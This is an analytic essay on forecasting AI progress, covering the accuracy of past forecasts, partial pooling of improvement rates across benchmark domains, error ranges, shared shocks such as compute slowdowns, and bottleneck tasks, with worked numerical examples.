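Surveys of experts mostly ask about milestones that have not yet been reached. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the lack of forecasts that can be checked against outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. They report that experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. Rewording the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, so the date is a poor guide.

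Opinion can also change faster than the trends. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought it would take another decade to make AI agents work. Two months later, new coding agents had changed his mind. METR's trend for models from 2024 onwards would have been a better guide to software progress over the following year than experts' pessimism in October.

### How do these errors compare with the technology hindcasts?

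The errors in AI forecasts are not unusually large for such a fast-moving technology. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, if a technology improves at 0.50 a year and has five past changes on record, a ten-month forecast of when it will reach a given level would typically be wrong by nine or ten months. The worst of the four trend forecasts for GPT-6 Astra was wrong by nine months, and the others by three months or less.

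Bias is harder to compare. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts showed almost no bias up to 11 years ahead. Many AI forecasts were too low, but they provide few independent tests. All four trend forecasts in the table have the same starting point and outcome, and three use overlapping sets of models. Forecasts for mathematics and software are also related, because reasoning models improved performance in both.

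Grouping the forecasts by when people made them leaves perhaps four tests: the 2021 benchmark forecasts, the 2022 tournament, the forecasts for 2025 and those for 2026. The forecasts were mainly too low in three tests and mainly too high in one. If each test were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 60 per cent of the time. The size of the errors in mathematics is stronger evidence of a problem than the direction of the errors across the tests, since a ten-month forecast of 13 per cent was very far from the actual result of 50 per cent.

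The forecasts for 2025 also come from people who expected unusually rapid progress, so their overshoot is weak evidence about forecasters in general. People are more likely to write about forecasts that went badly wrong than about roughly correct ones, whereas Farmer and Lafond scored every forecast their method produced.

AI records are also too short to test long forecasts. METR's time-horizon data cover about seven and a half years. If a forecaster estimates the rate from five yearly changes, the remaining data can test only two full one-year forecasts, and no forecast more than about two and a half years ahead. Most of the models in the record are recent, so the earliest rates are estimated from only a few data points.

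Some longer-term forecasts can soon be checked. If Ho and colleagues' trend holds, capability will reach about 4.4 on their scale by October 2028. METR predicted in 2025 that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a month requires about two more doublings of task length, which would take until 2027 at the current pace or around the end of that year at the old one.

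## How should a forecast treat domains that improve at different rates?

A forecast should give each AI domain its own improvement rate but pull it towards the average for similar domains, especially when the domain's record is short or noisy. It should also allow for events that speed up or slow down many domains at once. The method below has five steps: choose the unit and the domains, pool the rates, set the width of the range, allow for shared shocks, and test the result on past data. The figures in the worked example are illustrative but similar in size to the rates METR measured in 2025.

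### Choosing the unit and the domains

A forecast should first choose its unit of measurement, because the same progress can have very different rates in different units. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) instead tracks list prices across the market from February 2024 to October 2026, which fell by 71 per cent a year at constant capability. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* reports a much faster fall for one particular level of performance.

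| Price measured | Source | Yearly fall | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions | Epoch AI | 40-fold | 3.7 |
| Reaching a given score, five benchmarks | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 2.6 |
| List price at constant capability | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 71% | 1.2 |
| Price per token at constant capability | Zhu | 40% | 0.51 |
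| Average price that buyers paid per token | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 17% | 0.19 |

Someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model should use one of the first two rows, but forecasting AI companies' revenue per token requires the last row.

A capability forecast also has to hold the test setup constant. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 per cent on the coding benchmark *SWE-bench Verified* with a simple set of tools. With the best public set of tools, the same model scored 62.2 per cent. At METR's average slope, that difference corresponds to about two doublings of the time horizon. A record that starts with simple tools and ends with elaborate ones would therefore show most of a year's progress even if the model never changed.

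Costa argues that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measuring system. The forecast should specify the benchmark's version, the tools, the computing budget, the scoring method and whose results will settle it. After publishing an assessment of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI revised that year's best score on *OSWorld*, a test of computer use, from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent.

Next, the forecaster decides which benchmarks count as separate domains. Zhu proposes two tests for a new benchmark. One removes the effect of release date from every score and checks whether the new benchmark forms a factor of its own. The other checks whether several factors predict its scores better than a plain average of the other benchmarks does. The four benchmarks of paid work and tool use in Zhu's data failed the first test, so there is little reason to separate them from mathematics and science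 questions. But both tests compare models' scores, so a benchmark could pass them and still improve at the same rate as the rest.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates each domain's rate as a weighted average of its own record and the group's average:

forecast rate = w · (domain's own estimate) + (1 − w) · (group mean), where w = ω² / (ω² + s²)

Here ω is the standard deviation of the true rates across domains, and s is the standard error of the domain's own estimate. The domain's own record gets most of the weight when domains differ a lot (large ω), and the group mean gets most of it when that record is noisy (large s).

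Suppose the group mean is 2.4 doublings of the time horizon a year, ω is 0.8, and mathematics has a measured rate of 4.0 with a standard error of 0.8. The measured rate and the group mean each get a weight of one half, so the forecast rate is 3.2. Over three years, that gives 9.6 doublings instead of the 12 implied by the measured rate, which lowers the projected horizon by a factor of 5.3.

The forecast moves down because an unusually high estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. In this example, using only the domain's own record or only the group mean would give a typical error of 0.8 doublings a year. Averaging the two reduces the typical error to 0.57.

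The table applies the formula to four domains, with all rates in doublings a year.

| Domain | Measured rate | Standard error | Weight on own record | Forecast rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| Software | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Science questions | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 2.1 |
| Computer use | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 2.1 |

Computer use has the noisiest record, so its estimated rate of improvement moves most of the way to the group mean. This raises its three-year projection by a factor of about 4.

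We can also estimate ω from these measured rates. Their variance is 1.25, and subtracting the average squared standard error of 0.65 leaves 0.60 for true differences between domains. The square root of that gives an ω of about 0.8. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only four domains. The same data would be consistent with no true differences, or with differences several times as large, so a careful forecaster would try several values of ω. The forecast for mathematics would be 2.7 doublings a year if ω were 0.4, and 3.7 if it were 1.6.

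Pooling makes sense only for domains we would expect to be similar before seeing their rates. Tesla's self-driving system improved at 0.6 doublings a year. If that estimate had a standard error of 0.3, pooling it with the four domains above would raise it to 0.8. But driving has so little in common with those four that its own record is a better basis for a forecast.

A domain with no record would get the group mean, because its standard error is effectively infinite. That may be reasonable for a new kind of programming test, but it would be a bad way to forecast nursing.

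Researchers already use similar statistical models for benchmark scores. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes one that makes estimates of an AI model's accuracy more stable on tasks with few questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzes nine agent benchmarks together and separates the part of an AI model's performance that should carry over to new benchmarks from the part specific to a single benchmark. It warns that this kind of analysis will produce estimates even for benchmarks that have no AI models or tools in common, although the data contain no comparison between those benchmarks. Both papers pool scores at one date. Pooling rates of progress is harder because each domain supplies only one rate.

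### How wide should the range be?

In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the error variance of a forecast τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is the volatility and m the number of past yearly changes. The second part comes from error in the estimated rate. Pooling multiplies it by the weight w:

error variance = K² · (τ + w · τ²/m)

If the four records each cover three years and all their noise comes from yearly shocks, K is the standard error times √3. The formula then gives these ranges for growth in the time horizon over the next three years.

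| Domain | Median growth | Two-in-three range |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 780-fold | 100- to 6,000-fold |
| Software | 105-fold | 35- to 320-fold |
| Science questions | 86-fold | 17- to 430-fold |
| Computer use | 78-fold | 4- to 1,300-fold |

For mathematics, the typical error is about 2.9 doublings, so a given horizon would typically be reached eleven months earlier or later than forecast. Correcting for correlated shocks, as Farmer and Lafond do, would widen the range in doublings by about a fifth. Removing measurement error from the volatility estimate would narrow it.

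A three-year record is weak evidence of what will happen more than three years ahead. In a ten-year forecast for mathematics, the typical error grows to about seven doublings, a factor of 140, and well over half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the rate. The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is less likely over longer periods.

Three yearly changes are also too few to estimate K. The expected squared error in Farmer and Lafond's formula, in units of the estimated variance, is finite only when there are more than three changes. With exactly three, a 95 per cent range must extend 4.3 estimated standard deviations either side of the median, compared with 2.0 standard deviations when K is known. If the four domains were equally volatile and had independent shocks, estimating one K from all of them would reduce the 4.3 to 2.3.

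Another option is to borrow K from older technologies, using the link between improvement rates and volatility, but AI prices have fallen too fast for this to work. A thirteenfold yearly fall is a rate of 2.56. Farmer and Lafond fitted both a straight line and a power curve:

straight line: K = 0.02 + 0.76 × 2.56 ≈ 2.0

power curve: K = exp(−0.68) × 2.56^0.72 ≈ 1.0

Without pooling, a three-year forecast from a three-year record has an error factor of about 12 if volatility is 1.0 and more than 100 if it is 2.0. The two fits disagree because they extrapolate beyond the data, in which the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved at only 0.84 a year. Even for DNA sequencing, the fits give volatilities of 0.66 and 0.45, both below the measured 0.83. Pooling several AI records is a better way to estimate volatility.

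The formula leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's results, and all four fitted equally well. The 95 per cent interval for when AI reaches tasks that take a person 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033 with a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic curve. A forecaster who reports only one of these intervals omits much of the uncertainty.

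### Shared shocks and jobs that need several abilities

The ranges above treat each domain separately, but many questions depend on several domains at once. Suppose a job needs five abilities, and AI has a 70 per cent chance of acquiring each one by some date. The chance that it will have all five by then depends on how closely their arrivals are linked.

| Correlation between abilities | All five arrive | None arrives |
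|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

For the middle row, each ability gets a random score, and half the variance of each score comes from a source shared by all the abilities. AI gains the ability if its score passes a threshold that 70 per cent of scores pass. A higher correlation between abilities makes it more likely that AI can do the whole job, but also that it can do none of it. If the abilities were independent, AI would need a 93 per cent chance of gaining each one to have a 70 per cent chance of doing the whole job.

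A forecast should use the correlation between *forecast errors* in different domains. Correlations between benchmark scores, such as the average of 0.79 that Zhu found, can't replace it because they measure whether the same models do well on both tests.

Past forecasts give mixed evidence about how closely errors in different domains are linked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and skilled forecasters underestimated progress on all three benchmarks in an earlier study, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In a survey about 2025, some forecasts were too high and others too low. A forecaster could reasonably try error correlations of 0.3 and 0.7 between domains and report both results.

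A slowdown in the growth of computing power is one shock that would affect many domains. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this for software, assuming that computing power for training and experiments drives progress. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves that of time horizons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 per cent of horizon growth and computing power for the rest. If algorithms kept contributing at the same rate, halving the growth of computing power would slow horizon growth by only 27 per cent.

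In the worked example, the three-year median for mathematics would fall from 9.6 doublings to 7.0 or 4.8, depending on which account is right. The other three domains would slow at the same time, so the same cause could make all four forecasts wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions like this, so that decision-makers can see how a change in investment would alter the outcome.

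Breaks can also speed up progress in every domain. Epoch AI reports that its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster who notices such a change should raise the group mean and apply it even to domains whose own records are still too short to show the change.

A change in the rate of progress is hard to detect early. Ho and colleagues tested a break detector on simulated data. Under moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38 per cent of simulations with no change. If a forecaster thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the rate has doubled, an alarm should raise that chance to only about 32 per cent, even if the detector never misses a doubling. Until more data arrive, it would be better to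 publish separate forecasts for the old and new rates than to switch to the new one. On the real data, Ho and colleagues' method placed a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

### Testing the forecast against a single trend

To test partial pooling, a forecaster can go back to earlier dates and, using only the data available then, compare its forecasts with two others. One gives every domain the group's rate, and the other gives each domain its own measured rate. If pooling does no better than the group's rate, the extra complexity isn't justified.

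The gain from pooling will be hard to see even if the method is right. In the worked example, a single trend and separate trends would both have typical three-year errors of about 3.4 doublings, and pooling would reduce this to 2.9. Most of the remaining error comes from future shocks, which no choice of rates can remove. With four related domains and one or two separate three-year periods, the three forecasts could easily rank in the wrong order by chance.

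Pimpale and colleagues ran a similar test on benchmark scores. Using 38 language models and six benchmarks, they repeatedly fitted their methods to earlier models and predicted the best scores of later ones. Extending each benchmark's own trend over time gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. They also tried a two-stage method, which forecasts a single measure of general capability and then converts it into a score on each benchmark. Its typical error was 8.2 points when the measure was the first principal component of the scores, and 9.5 points when it was an Elo rating based on people's choices between models' answers.

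This supports sharing information between domains, at least over short periods. The method gave each benchmark its own difficulty and its own sensitivity to general capability, which corresponds to a shared trend that affects some benchmarks more than others. The test included few leading models, and some of its forecast periods lasted only two months.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the method with Elo ratings to forecast three agent benchmarks for January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results at the end of 2025, along with the median predictions of 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest. On *RE-Bench*, a test of machine-learning research, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts.

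| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-bench Verified* (coding) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| *Cybench* (cybersecurity) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| *RE-Bench* (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| *OSWorld* (computer use) | no forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| *FrontierMath* (very hard mathematics) | no forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

The shared trend was slightly too high for coding and much too low for cybersecurity, and the survey was about as far off on both. For *RE-Bench*, the survey was far closer than the trend. Pimpale and colleagues expected their trend forecast for *RE-Bench* to be too low because they had based it on tests in which researchers put little effort into getting the best from each model. They predicted that AI would match the human experts around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI matched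 them about a year before the predicted date, on the five of the seven tasks for which Epoch AI had results.

An error in one shared trend would push all the forecasts in the same direction, so it can't explain why the coding and cybersecurity forecasts erred in opposite directions. The two domains may have improved at different rates, or developers may have begun to work harder on *Cybench*, which had received much less attention than *SWE-bench Verified* when Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast. Five benchmarks over one year aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but they show that even a forecast based on a good shared trend must allow for errors specific to each domain.

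### Does AI belong with older technologies?

One objection is that the technology record is the wrong reference class for AI. Farmer and Lafond's method assumes that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, but no technology in their data improved nearly as fast as AI prices have fallen. AI can also do some research, unlike the technologies they studied.

The objection is right about the rates. If we pooled AI prices with Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, the group mean would be 0.11 a year and ω about 0.15. With a volatility of 1.0 and a three-year record, AI's estimate would get a weight of only 0.07. The forecast rate would be 0.27, which means a fall of 24 per cent a year for a price that had been falling by 92 per cent a year. AI's measured rate is also about four standard deviations from the group mean, which is a good reason to leave it out of the group.

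The procedure therefore uses rates and volatilities from AI records. It uses older technologies only for how errors grow with the forecast span. That growth has a more general basis, since accumulating shocks and an uncertain rate would affect forecasts of almost anything that changes over time. Farmer and Lafond offer their method as a simple benchmark for comparing other forecasts.

The claim that forecast errors grow this way is still mostly untested for AI, because the records are so short. If AI is unlike every earlier technology, the error ranges should probably be wider. Forecasters who reject the technology record should still publish an error range.

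### If AI speeds up its own research

AI may also speed up its own progress, in which case a forecast that assumes a constant rate would be too low. The size of this effect depends partly on how well fast research tasks can make up for slow ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the slowest task limits total output, however fast the others go. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a value of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

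Suppose research consists of five equally important tasks, and AI makes four of them ten times as fast. In the standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another, output does not change when σ is 0. It rises 4.5-fold when σ is 0.61 and 5.7-fold when σ is 0.83. Even if AI made the four tasks infinitely fast, output would rise only about 12-fold at 0.61, because the fifth task would limit it.

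A lagging domain, such as the choice of research questions, could therefore slow progress in the leading ones.

A forecaster can handle this objection by adding a scenario in which the group mean rises each year and assigning it an explicit probability. Suppose the mean starts at 2.4 doublings a year and rises by 20 per cent each year after the first. After three years the total is 8.7 doublings, compared with 7.2 at a constant rate, a difference that ordinary shocks could hide. After six years the totals are 23.8 and 14.4, a much larger gap. The possibility of acceleration is therefore another reason to distrust long forecasts, but it matters much less for the next year or two.

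### The slowest task

Even accurate forecasts for each domain may be a poor guide to economic effects if those effects depend on whatever AI does worst. METR argues that the date when AI research or the whole economy is automated will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. It also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, so at 2.4 doublings a year, the tasks with the shortest horizons would be about four years behind those with the longest, even if every domain improved at the same rate.

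A forecast of full job automation should concentrate on the required ability that AI is least likely to acquire. If a job requires five abilities, and AI has a 95 per cent chance of acquiring each of four but only a 20 per cent chance of acquiring the fifth, its chance of doing the whole job is at most 20 per cent, however those chances are correlated.

Partial pooling needs care because it raises the estimated rate of slow domains. In the worked example, it raised computer use from 1.4 to 2.1 doublings a year. If a job needed ten more doublings in that domain, pooling would bring the forecast date forward from about seven years away to just under five. That adjustment is right if the low estimate is mostly noise, but badly wrong if the domain has a real obstacle that the others lack. Before pooling a slow domain, the forecaster should check for such obstacles, which could include slow physical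 trials or information that no one has written down.

Some economic effects can appear before AI masters the tasks on which it improves most slowly. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. That October, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. Customers were paying for the tasks AI could already do, so forecasters should predict revenue separately, based on its own record.
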